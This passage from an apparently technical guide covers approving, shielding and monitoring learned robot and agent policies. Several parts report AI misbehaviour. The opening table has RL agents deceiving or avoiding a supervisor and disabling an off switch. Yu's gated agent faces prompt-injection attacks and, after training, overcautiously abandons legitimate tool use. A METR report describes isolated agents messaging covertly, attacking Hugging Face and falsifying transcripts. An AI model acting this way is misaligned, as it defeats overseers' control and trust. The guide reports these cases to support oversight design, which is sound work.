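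| Algorithm | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action attempted in reality | Points earned on the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 3 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to ignore the supervisor, empirical Sarsa learned to avoid it, and evolution strategies learned to deceive it. Each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 training runs, and none of the algorithms learned to be honest in both settings. Langlois and Everitt argue that ignoring the supervisor is the preferable result, because the attempted exploit shows that the reward is faulty.

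But ignoring interventions has a drawback. In two further tests, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone but "drank" whisky that made their later actions erratic, while the other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

A delivery robot trained by Q-learning under a shield might therefore continue to choose the doorway every time, with the shield correcting it. The traces would look compliant even though the policy was not. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly conclude that the shield has to stay on, because even if training penalizes the policy for each corrected action, nothing guarantees that the final policy will avoid those actions.

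The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that training keeps trying every action in every state. A strict shield prevents this, so the policy's estimate for a blocked action may never change from its initial value, and the theory cannot be used to predict whether the policy would choose that action. The owners have to test this, which they can do by logging the policy's proposed action alongside the executed one and by running the policy in a simulator where the checker records violations without intervening. In the CartPole study described earlier, networks trained under forced rules did worse than ordinary ones once the rules were turned off.

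### Training on the checker's verdicts

Instead of only blocking actions, the checker can supply training examples. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, does this with a gate that allows or denies an agent's tool calls according to written security rules. The agent runs on the language model Qwen3-8B and works on banking, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo, including its prompt-injection attacks. The method has four steps:

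1. Let the agent attempt the training tasks several times, and replay every run through the gate.
2. Fine-tune the model on runs that completed the task with no denied call.
3. Pair such runs with runs of the same task that contained a denied call, and cut each bad run off just after that call.
4. Train the model on these pairs to make the good run more likely relative to the bad one.

On tasks held back from training, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 35.5% to 39.9%. When Yu used failed runs without violations as the bad examples, the violation rate was still 31.9%, so most of the improvement came from the gate's verdicts. However, the same gate chose the examples and counted the violations, so any mistakes in its rules affected both.

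Part of the improvement came from avoiding the guarded tools altogether. The table gives the number of permitted calls per 100 held-out runs.

| Tool | Legitimate uses in the pool of training runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money (banking) | 0 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Create calendar event (travel) | 25 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Create file (office), which no rule restricts | 81 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

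With no permitted payments in the pool, "never send money" and "send money only to approved recipients" fit the examples equally well. This is the yellow-vest problem again, because the model needs both permitted and forbidden payments to learn what separates them. The pool had no permitted payments because the only successful ones came from a task on which the gate wrongly refused them.

The calendar result shows that having examples of both legitimate and bad use is not enough. The pool contained 25 legitimate uses, but the agent still stopped creating events on held-out travel tasks, and its success on travel tasks that required such a change fell from 64.3% to zero. Yu then rebuilt the pairs from the full pool, with at most two bad examples of each tool for every legitimate one. This helped with office tasks, but the agent still completed none of those travel tasks. One possible reason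 is that the pairs compare whole runs, which may differ in many ways besides the condition that made a call acceptable. The gate also refused a legitimate calendar entry in one held-out travel task, so its rules for that tool were unreliable.

Yu also tested the model on 41 matched situations in which one version of a call was permitted and another forbidden. The trained model never made the forbidden call, which the original model had made 56.1% of the time, and it made the permitted one slightly more often than before (24.4% against 19.5%). All its permitted calls were payments or emails, so it had learned some of the distinction for those tools but avoided hotel bookings and calendar entries completely.

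A violation rate alone can't show this kind of avoidance. On a separate airline benchmark, a model trained on similar pairs had no violations in 60 simulated conversations because it never changed a booking. The delivery robot's owners should count how often it uses the lift as well as how often it misuses it. Before training, they should also look for legitimate actions that the checker refuses, which Yu recommends doing by replaying the original model's runs through the gate.

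Yu keeps the gate in place after training. The gate then intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2%, so the trained model still depended on it.

### A separate standard for the built-in check

Once a shield is in operation, the share of executed actions that match the library is weak evidence about the policy. Every executed action can match the library whether the policy proposes an unapproved action once in 10,000 decisions or once in five.

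The Boeing 787's packet test stopped being useful as a test in the same way. Once it was built into the aircraft's software, the software treated misaligned packets as events to handle rather than as faults, so frequent faults could go unnoticed. As Tate and colleagues argue, a built-in check needs a new external standard.

For the delivery robot, the new standard might limit interventions to one in 1,000 decisions, require the fallback to clear the doorway within ten seconds, and limit how long passengers wait for the lift. The owners can measure the first two from logs of the policy's proposals and the shield's replacements. For the third, they should use the lift's records, because the shield's description of the doorway may be wrong.

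## States and behaviours the library does not cover

When no entry matches, the checker gives the same result whether the corridor is full of smoke or the robot has found a quicker way to turn round. The owners need to tell these cases apart because each needs a different detector and a different response.

### Four ways to fall outside the library

Suppose the checker works one step at a time, so that it reads only the current state and action.

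| Case | Example | Can a check of single steps detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| New state | Smoke fills a corridor, and the laser scanner reports obstacles on every side | Yes, if the description preserves the difference |
| Familiar action in an unapproved context | The robot enters the lift as usual, but the fire alarm is sounding | Yes, if the log includes the alarm |
| New behaviour in a familiar state | A trolley blocks an ordinary corridor, and the robot pushes it aside | Yes, if the log shows the contact |
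| Approved steps in an unapproved whole | The robot makes 20 brief attempts to board the lift, one after another | No, unless the description includes earlier steps |

A coarse description map can make a new state look familiar. If the map classes any obstacle of roughly the right size as a person, it describes smoke in a corridor as "corridor, still, doors closed, person in path", which matches "Stop for a person". Detectors of new states therefore usually work on the raw readings.

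The doorway parking from the first section is a new behaviour in a familiar state. The robot had stood in the lift doorway thousands of times during training, so a detector that compares readings with the training data would rate the incident as normal. Such a detector can show when the policy is outside its experience, but not whether people approved what it does in familiar states.

The 20 attempts use the loophole mentioned earlier. Each stays within the lift entry's ten-second limit, but at nine seconds each they hold up the lift for three minutes in total. The owners could add a count of recent attempts to the description and permit only three in ten minutes. A check of single steps would then refuse the fourth, but this works only if somebody has thought to count attempts. Otherwise, the checker has to compare whole runs.

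### Distance and disagreement

One way to detect a new state is to measure how far the current readings x lie from the training average μ. Mahalanobis distance takes into account how measurements normally vary together. In its squared form, it is

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where the matrix Σ records the spread of each measurement and its correlation with the others. Suppose the delivery robot's speed and motor current have a correlation of 0.9, because driving faster takes more current. If both are two standard deviations above average, z is about 4.2. If the speed is two above and the current two below, z is 80, perhaps because someone is pushing the robot. Checking each measurement separately would rate the two readings as equally unusual.

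Another method is to train several models on different samples of the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses the average squared difference from the mean prediction. Suppose five models predict how far the robot will travel in the next half-second. On a dry floor they predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 metres, and on a wet floor 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The score is 500 times as high on the wet floor because the training data did not determine what the models should predict there.

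The disagreement score does not depend on what the robot does next. If all five models predict that the robot will move half a metre, but a jammed wheel stops it after 0.2 metres, the score stays low. A detector based on prediction error would compare the predicted distance with the actual one and raise an alarm.

### Stored activation patterns

A third method looks inside the network. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build a monitor for image classifiers as follows:

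1. After training, run the training images through the network again.
2. For each image that the network classifies correctly, record which units in a layer near the output are on (1) and which are off (0).
3. Store these patterns in a separate set for each class.
4. Add every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance γ of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ.
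5. In operation, give a warning if the current pattern is missing from the set for the class that the network has chosen.

To apply this to the delivery robot, the owners could keep one set for each action. Suppose the layer has three units and, in all the stored decisions to stop, only the third was on.

| Tolerance | Patterns accepted for "stop" |
|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 001 |
| γ = 1 | 001, 000, 011, 101 |
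| γ = 2 | All except 110 |

If the network now chooses to stop with the pattern 111, which differs from 001 in two positions, the monitor gives a warning at γ = 1 but not at γ = 2. With so few units, a tolerance of 2 accepts nearly every pattern. In a layer of 40 units, which has about a trillion possible patterns, it would add only 820 around each stored one.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a network that reads handwritten digits and misclassifies 1.19% of them. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

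| Tolerance | Images flagged | Share of flagged images misclassified | Share of all misclassified images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| γ = 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| γ = 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

With a wider tolerance, each warning is more likely to indicate an error, but more errors go unflagged. Cheng and colleagues point out that a warning is always correct in one sense, because the pattern is absent from the stored set and its neighbourhood. But at a tolerance of γ = 2, the network's output was correct for two-thirds of the flagged images.

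Step 2 needs some thought for a policy, because the best action in a given state may be unknown. The owners could store patterns only from runs that people have approved. The monitor would then compare the network's current internal state with those patterns.

Later versions use several bits per unit to record how strongly each unit responds. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four increasing levels, the neighbouring levels 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are two levels apart, differ in only one.

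More recent monitors read the internal features of robot policies. In a real-robot task with cups, the best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 8 of 14 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. It caught all six failures on the second cup but missed all four on the first, because those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned about.

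### Error rates in a 2026 evaluation

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared fifteen detectors on ten learned policies in each of six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, a video game and a walking humanoid. A third of the way through a run, they introduced one of four faults: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in all the readings, or a stuck actuator.

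Each faulty run was scored against a matching fault-free run at the same time step. Using the same time step matters because many scores drift upwards during a normal run. When late steps were compared with early ones instead, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find a fault in runs that had none.

The table shows five of the detectors. The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured at a stricter threshold that flags about 5% of fault-free steps.

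| Detector | False-alarm rate | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Disagreement between models | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Prediction error, one model | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Prediction error, several probabilistic models (PEDM) | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Forward and backward prediction (ACTI) | 12.8% | 11.1 |

Mittag and colleagues' own method, ACTI, uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next one. The detector compares how well the two predictions fit, measures how unusual the result is for that point in a run, and averages over the last 20 steps. A version with only the forward model had about the same false-alarm rate and raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner, so they recommend it.

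Even 12.8% is high for a detector that can stop a robot. If the delivery robot makes one decision a second for eight hours, the detector would flag about 3,700 decisions a day when nothing was wrong. Many would be consecutive, so the robot would be interrupted fewer times than that, but still far too often. *RAPT* (2026), which detects unfamiliar conditions for humanoid robots, instead measures how many bad runs a detector catches when it may flag only 0.5% of good ones. In simulation, its method caught 34 percentage points more than the best alternative. The gap was smaller on a measure that averages over all thresholds, so an average can hide the differences that matter most in use.

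Detection also depends heavily on the type of fault. *OOD-RL-Bench*, by Mittag and colleagues, tested detectors on one lunar-lander policy. The best detector for noisy sensors caught 95% of faulty steps with almost no false alarms. At the same detection rate, the best false-alarm rate was 48.7% for faults that grew gradually and 84.6% for delayed readings, compared with about 95% for a detector no better than chance. A delayed reading is an ordinary reading at the wrong moment, so a detector that looks at each reading by itself can't recognise it. Similarly, a detector that looks at each action by itself can't recognise a familiar action in an unapproved context.

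Neither evaluation tested a policy that shows a new behaviour in a familiar state. The researchers kept the policies fixed and altered the sensors, actuators or physics around them. In the comparison of fifteen detectors, they applied three of the four faults only to the recorded readings after the run, so those faults could not affect the policies' actions.

Novelty also predicts failure imperfectly. In a sorting task reported in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, one detector caught 93% of failed runs but flagged 80% of successful ones, while another caught 57% of failed runs and flagged 23% of successful ones. Conformal calibration can limit false alarms, but its guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) acknowledges.

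### Stopping, falling back, asking or slowing down

If the Good-Turing estimate from the earlier section is right and 6% of runs include a state or behaviour the library does not cover, a robot that makes 40 trips a day will have two or three such trips daily, so its owners need to plan the response in advance. The table compares four options in two situations.

| Response | Smoke in a corridor | Fire alarm during a lift ride |
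|---|---|---|
| Stop | Avoids driving into anyone, but may obstruct people leaving | Leaves the robot in a lift that firefighters may need |
| Fall back to a simple controller | Clears the corridor if the robot can still find a bay | Clears the lift if the controller can drive out at the next stop |
| Ask a person | Helps if someone is free to answer | Helps only if the answer arrives before the doors close again |
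| Continue under tighter limits | Works if the sensors still detect obstacles in time | Does not help, because the ride itself is the problem |

Stopping is a good default only where the robot can safely stay. In the zones of the earlier description map, the delivery robot can stand indefinitely in a bay or at the charger, and for a while in a wide corridor, but it shouldn't stay in the lift or on the threshold. The owners can record how long the robot can safely stay in each zone, and have the checker use this to choose its response. Some systems have no safe place to stop. The fixed-wing aeroplane that Majumdar and Tedrake flew among obstacles would fall if its motor and controls shut down. A software agent that stops after taking a payment but before making the booking leaves a customer without a ticket.

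Stopping is also unsafe when an opponent keeps acting. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2025) studies an agent that defends a simulated computer network. The attacker and defender both act at every time step, so a defender that does nothing lets the attacker act unopposed.

The monitor is intended to pass unfamiliar situations to human experts. It flags a transition from state s to state s′ after action a if the estimated probability of that transition in the training data is below a threshold ρ. For example, suppose removing a malicious file left the machine clean in 97 of 100 training cases and still infected in three. With ρ = 1%, neither result triggers an alarm. If the machine instead becomes unreachable, which never happened in training, the monitor flags it. The expert may understand the situation better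 than the agent, but the network needs protection until the expert replies, so asking a person works best alongside a fallback, such as isolating the affected machine.

Tighter limits can keep a system useful when the owners know what makes the new state dangerous. As calculated earlier, the delivery robot needs 1.2 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If smoke reduces the scanner's range to half a metre, the robot can still stop in time from 0.6 metres per second, because it then needs only 0.48 metres. But this calculation assumes the scanner detects every obstacle within half a metre. If the smoke also produces false readings or hides people, slowing down may not be enough.

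### Justified speculative control

The responses above all restrict what the policy may do. But in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) propose justified speculative control, which limits a learning system to verified actions while the model of the environment is accurate and lets it try other actions when the model fails.

The method starts with equations for how the system moves and a computer-checked proof that certain actions are safe under those equations. Two monitors come from this proof. A control monitor decides whether a proposed action is one that the proof covers. A model monitor decides whether the last movement was consistent with the equations. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

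1. Check the last movement with the model monitor.
2. If it fits the model, let the learner choose only among actions that the control monitor accepts.
3. If it does not fit, let the learner choose any action.
4. Carry out the action, and update the learner with the result.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the example of a car that must stop before an obstacle. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control.) The car can accelerate at a rate A or brake at a rate B, and disturbances can change either by up to D. If it makes a new decision every T seconds, it may accelerate at speed v only if its distance from the obstacle is more than

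vT + (A + D)T²/2 + (v + (A + D)T)² / (2(B − D)).

The first two terms are the distance it may cover before its next decision, and the last is the distance it then needs to brake. For a delivery robot with v = 0.8, A = 0.4, B = 0.6, D = 0.1 and T = 0.2, in metres and seconds, the total is 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.98 metres. If a box is 0.9 metres away, the control monitor rejects acceleration and permits braking.

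Now suppose the floor is wet. The model predicts that braking for 0.2 seconds will reduce the robot's speed by between 0.10 and 0.14 metres per second, but the speed drops by only 0.03. The model monitor detects the mismatch. The proof no longer shows that braking will stop the robot before the box, and turning into a side passage might be better. A strict library would still require braking, because it is the only approved action.

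While the model is wrong, a refined version instead rewards the learner for reducing the gap between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. This encourages the learner to return to conditions that the model describes. In experiments with a simple model of a car's adaptive cruise control, Fulton and Platzer found that this tended to return the system to those conditions quickly.

While the model is accurate, the learner cannot enter a state that the proof rules out. Once the model fails, this guarantee holds only if the size of the error has a known limit. The learner may also need many attempts to find a good response, but a robot sliding towards a box has only one attempt. The method is easiest to justify when every verified action is likely to fail and an unverified one has a real chance of working. In a lift full of people, a tested fallback is better than letting the learner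 choose freely, even if no proof covers the situation.

Fulton and Platzer also describe a more cautious extension that keeps several possible models. It discards any model that the observations contradict and permits only actions that are safe under all the rest. Suppose the robot can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared on a dry floor but only 0.1 on a wet one. From 0.4 metres per second, it needs 0.16 metres to stop on the dry floor and 0.8 on the wet one. If a box is half a metre away, the robot is not allowed to travel at that speed until its observations have ruled out the wet floor. The safety guarantee holds as long as one of the models is accurate. If the observations contradict all of them, Fulton and Platzer would consider an unverified model only as a last resort.

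### Harmful and useful novelty

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, simulated agents playing against each other learned strategies that the researchers had not programmed. Hiders earned reward for staying out of the seekers' sight, and seekers for finding them. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place.

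The agents also exploited faults in the simulator. Seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor to a shelter, because the simulator let an agent propel itself without touching the ground. Some hiders used errors in the contact physics to force ramps out through the walls of the playing area.

A library that contained only running, chasing and hiding would have blocked the box surfing and the vanishing ramps, but also the shelters and the ordinary use of ramps that made the experiment interesting. A library of permitted effects could have separated the exploits from the useful behaviours better, by allowing agents to move objects within the playing area but not through its walls. Letting the exploits run in a simulator did little damage and exposed the faults. The danger would come from transferring such a policy to real robots, because box surfing does not work in the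 real world.

Novel behaviour can be useful. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised commentators with its 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and some thought the move was a mistake. Based on human games, AlphaGo estimated that a human player had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to regard the move as brilliant.

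A library of moves that strong players commonly make would have excluded AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, even though the move was legal and a library based on the rules of Go would have allowed it. A strict check against human play would have prevented AlphaGo from playing a strong move, and might have lost it the game. But unusual moves should not be accepted automatically either. In the fourth game of the match, AlphaGo responded to an unexpected move by Lee with several odd moves that were bad, and it lost.

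How unusual a behaviour is therefore says little about whether to allow it. The possible gain and harm matter more. Suppose a new behaviour is useful with probability q, in which case it brings a gain G, and otherwise causes harm H. On average, allowing it pays only if

qG > (1 − q)H, or q > H / (G + H).

In Go, a bad move can at worst lose the game, and a good move can win it. If the gain G and the harm H are equal, the move needs only a better than even chance of being useful. AlphaGo could also examine likely continuations before it played. For the delivery robot, a new way of using the lift might save one minute if it works, or hold up ten people for four minutes each if it doesn't. If the owners count everyone's minutes equally, q, the chance that the behaviour is useful, must exceed 40/41, or about 98%. They should refuse the behaviour in the building and try it in a simulator, where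 H is close to zero. If it works well there, they can consider approving it as a new entry.

### Unlisted behaviour by a group of agents

Several systems can also produce an unapproved result together when each takes only approved steps. Suppose the owners buy three more delivery robots. Each robot rides the lift only when there is room for it, but at lunchtime the four take up most of the space on every trip. A checker that examines each robot separately finds nothing wrong, because no entry in the library limits the number of robots in the lift.

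*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a much more serious case. In July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of its agents' hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

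Some of this was detectable in a single agent's record. METR found that agents joined in attacking an outside company even though they recognised that the attack was not part of the task. A library that permitted only actions against the assigned target could have flagged it.

The coordination was harder to recognise from one agent's record. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group, and one such run viewed separately could look like an ordinary failure. A checker would need to combine the agents' records and compare them with a library entry for the group. Since these agents were meant to be isolated, that entry could have been a simple rule that they exchange no messages.

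Any such check also needs records that the agents cannot change. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The delivery robots' owners could use the lift's own records of its load and door times. Owners of software agents could use logs from the services the agents share, provided the agents cannot write to those logs.

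## Approving learned logic and renewing approval after it changes

Before the delivery robot starts work, someone has to sign an approval and specify what it covers. For hand-written software, the approval can cover the code. For a learned policy, it could cover the training process, the weights (the numbers that training produced), the behaviour under stated conditions, or a range of future changes.

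### Tracing a requirement through code and through weights

Suppose the owners require the robot to leave the lift doorway within ten seconds, and a programmer codes this rule by hand. Lines 212 to 219 of the program start a timer and drive the robot clear, and test 31 measures how long it stays. A reviewer can trace each requirement to its code and test, to confirm that neither is missing, or trace each line of code back to the requirement it serves. A line that kept the robot in the doorway until its next parcel was ready would serve no requirement, so the reviewer could find the fault without running the program.

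In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) explain why this is harder for a network trained on labelled examples. The examples serve as detailed requirements, because each one shows the output wanted for one input. Engineers can link examples to a requirement when the inputs are a few measurable quantities, such as airspeed and altitude, but a camera pixel doesn't correspond to anything in a requirement about people. As the first section explained, no part of the finished network traces neatly back to a requirement either.

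Performance figures do not show whether a network has learned the logic that was approved. A network that recognises people in 99% of test images might make all its errors on people in lift doorways. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but may brake whenever it sees a certain shade of red. That vehicle would still pass tests with ordinary stop signs.

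Researchers can restore part of the trace by finding patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to terms in a requirement, such as "person in path". Agogino and colleagues describe a method for doing this. A verification tool can then check on the network itself that the pattern always leads to a stop. The result depends on the pattern meaning what the engineers think it means. If it actually responds to yellow vests, the robot may not stop for a person without one, even though the check passed.

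### Four possible objects of approval

| What the approver signs for | Evidence needed | What remains unapproved |
|---|---|---|
| The training process | Where the data came from, how well they cover the operating conditions, and proof that training never used the test data | The particular network that comes out |
| A fixed set of weights | Tests and proofs on this version, and a way to confirm that the robot is running it | Any later version, and use in other conditions |
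| A behaviour under stated conditions | Runs of a named version, sampled from those conditions and compared with the library entry | Whatever the policy does elsewhere |
| A range of future changes | Limits on each change, tests it must pass, and an analysis of its side effects | Any change outside the range |

Approving the process alone is weak, because the same process can produce good and bad policies, as it did with Liu's eight CartPole policies.

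The approver also has to know what each dataset is for. Suppose 1% of real lift rides include a wheelchair user. Raising that share to half of the training examples may help the network learn what to do, but the data then no longer reflect how often wheelchair users ride the lift. Agogino and colleagues consider this kind of deliberate imbalance useful when training a network to sort inputs into classes. Estimating the failure rate in service still requires test data in the real proportions.

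Approving weights is more definite because the owners can compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that in practice changes if any weight does, and check that the robot's copy has the same hash. However, engineers often convert a trained network to run on the robot's hardware, and may remove unused parts in the process. Agogino and colleagues therefore want its performance checked again after conversion. The approval should also cover the code that prepares the sensor readings and the code that processes the network's output, since a change in either can alter what the robot does even if the weights stay the same.

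A library entry records that a behaviour is approved, but the evidence for it comes from a particular version of the policy, so the owners need to approve the behaviour and that version's weights together.

### Aviation guidance on fixed networks

Aviation guidance has so far focused on the training process and the fixed network it produces. Agogino and colleagues consider only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Operators may collect new data and retrain, but this produces another fixed network to replace the first, so the approver always has a specific version to assess. The NASA report lists kinds of evidence but does not specify how much is enough for a given level of danger. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, so it would not cover the delivery robot's policy.

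The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the whole system to its parts, as they do for conventional systems. Much of its guidance is still in draft.

| Document | Date | Scope | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | AI that assists people or acts under their oversight | Published guidance |
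| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and operation with little or no human intervention | Draft |

The 2025 notice responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA intends it as a framework that other areas of aviation can adopt later. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each area. EASA's list of its recent work, prepared for a conference in September 2026, does not include that notice. According to the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rulemaking builds on Issue 02. Reinforcement learning entered the concept papers only with the proposed Issue 03, on which EASA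 (2026) took comments until 12 August. A manufacturer with a policy like the delivery robot's would therefore work mainly from a draft.

EASA also wants assurance effort to match the risk and how far people rely on the system. For example, a tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if people independently verify all its output, but it does need qualification if they rely on that output in safety-related work without this check. By the same reasoning, the delivery robot's owners should approve the library checker as well as the policy, because a checker that can release an action without human review is part of what keeps people safe.

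### Task-based certification and learning in service

The Department of Defense guidebook comes closer to approving behaviour. In task-based certification, evaluators divide a mission into tasks, build realistic scenarios for each, and measure results such as accuracy, completion time and safety. They withhold the certificate for a task until the system has shown it can perform that task reliably, so the delivery robot might not yet be certified to ride lifts.

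With this approach, evaluators judge whether the system can do the job, without tracing each requirement into the weights. But writing good scenarios and choosing measures takes time, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that judging complex decisions can be subjective.

Approval is even harder when a policy keeps learning in service, which the guidebook calls dynamic learning, because its old test results may no longer apply. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would have to notice this change, which might be slight, decide whether it was appropriate, and work out how the vehicle would now behave around other brown ground.

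Repeated small changes can make performance drift. In catastrophic forgetting, new learning eventually replaces nearly all of the original training. A policy is especially likely to forget how to handle rare situations because everyday experience seldom includes them. For example, a delivery robot that learned from every trip might no longer respond properly to a fire alarm after 10,000 corridor trips without one.

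The Department of Defense expects testing to continue after a system enters service, whether or not the policy keeps learning. It recommends collecting logs and user feedback, repeating realistic tests, and using red teams (specialists who try to make the system fail). This costs money and can disrupt normal work, and the logs may raise privacy problems. The robot's owners would need to set aside time on the lifts for tests long after the first approval.

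### Why retraining changes other behaviours

Owners can certify tasks separately, but one network often performs all of them with the same weights. The invented speed network from the earlier section on passed checks shows what can follow. It sets the robot's speed from the distance x to the nearest person:

speed = 0.5 × max(0, x − 1) − 0.5 × max(0, x − 3).

Suppose the owners want the robot to go slightly faster at 2 metres, so they retrain the network on examples at that distance with a target of 0.7 metres per second instead of 0.5. Suppose also that training adjusts only the two multipliers. At 2 metres the second term is zero, so the examples cannot affect its multiplier, and training changes only the first multiplier, from 0.5 to 0.7.

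| Distance to nearest person | Speed before | Speed after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0 | 0 |
| 2 metres | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 metres | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 metres | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 metres | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The network now does what the owners wanted at 2 metres and still stops at 1 metre. But in a nearly empty corridor it drives at 2.8 metres per second, about twice walking pace, which violates "Follow corridor". Nobody trained it to do this, but the first multiplier affects the speed at every distance above 1 metre, and nothing in the new examples preserved the old speeds.

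In real training, mixing old examples with the new ones can reduce such side effects, but it cannot rule them out in situations that neither set covers. Similarly, training Yu's agent not to make forbidden tool calls also stopped it from creating legitimate calendar events.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires further testing after a system changes. Testers must identify any new operating states and check that critical safety features still work. New or revised states need their own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole system again. Engineers can find these changes in a hand-written state machine by comparing two versions of the code, but they have to run a retrained network to look for them.

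A quick first step is to give both versions the same logged observations and list every decision on which they differ. In the speed example, a log of one empty corridor would expose the fault. However, the log contains only states that the old version reached, so the owners also need fresh runs of the new version.

| Existing evidence | What it depends on | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs for each entry | The policy | Repeat, even for entries that the owners did not mean to change |
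| Proofs about the network, extracted rules, stored activation patterns | The exact weights | Redo |
| Threshold for a match | Scores of approved runs | Recalibrate on newly reviewed runs |
| Actions that a shield permits | The safety rule and the model of the building | Keep, if both still hold |
| Proof for a hand-written fallback | The fallback controller and its stated limits | Keep, but test the handover from the new policy |

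The repeated tests can take longer than the interval between updates. If each of the five original entries needed its own 300 trips, the total would be 1,500, or about 38 days at 40 trips a day. Owners who retrained every month could not finish these on the real robot before the next update. However, one trip may test several entries, and a good simulator can replace much of the testing on the real robot.

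### Medical-device changes approved in advance

Regulators can also approve a range of changes before they happen. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one, as long as it follows the plan.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI divides a plan into three parts:

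1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria, and a version that fails them does not go into use.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

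In a 2019 discussion paper that preceded these plans, the FDA described software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer might get advance agreement to retrain the software so that it raises fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the manufacturer then found that the new version could predict instability 15 minutes ahead, offering that prediction to hospitals would be a new use outside the agreed range and would need a new review.

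The delivery robot's owners could write a similar plan that allows retraining on new corridor layouts but not on new types of load. The acceptance tests should cover every entry in the library, as the speed example shows. They should also flag any behaviour that matches no entry, to catch unexpected side effects.

If a rule allows each version's success rate to be up to half a percentage point below its predecessor's, ten updates could lower the rate from 99% to 94% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one originally approved limits the total loss to half a point.

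### Adding and retiring library entries

Like the policy, the library changes. For example, if the delivery robot gets stuck in a dead end because no entry allows it to reverse, its owners may want to add "Reverse out of a dead end".

1. **Propose the entry.** The proposal states the requirement behind it, the permitted actions, the conditions and the limits. Here the robot may reverse slowly for up to five metres when its scanner detects walls ahead and on both sides.

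2. **Test it alone.** The owners sample dead ends from the building and check that the robot gets out of them within the limits.

3. **Test it with the other entries.** The Department of Defense warns that parts which work well separately may fail together. Adding one entry to a library of five creates ten possible handovers, five into the new behaviour and five out of it. In this case, the tests find two faults. The scanner faces forwards, so "Stop for a person" does not work while the robot reverses. And a lift also has walls ahead and on both sides, so the new entry would let the robot back out into people waiting to board. The owners add a rear sensor and exclude the lift from the conditions.

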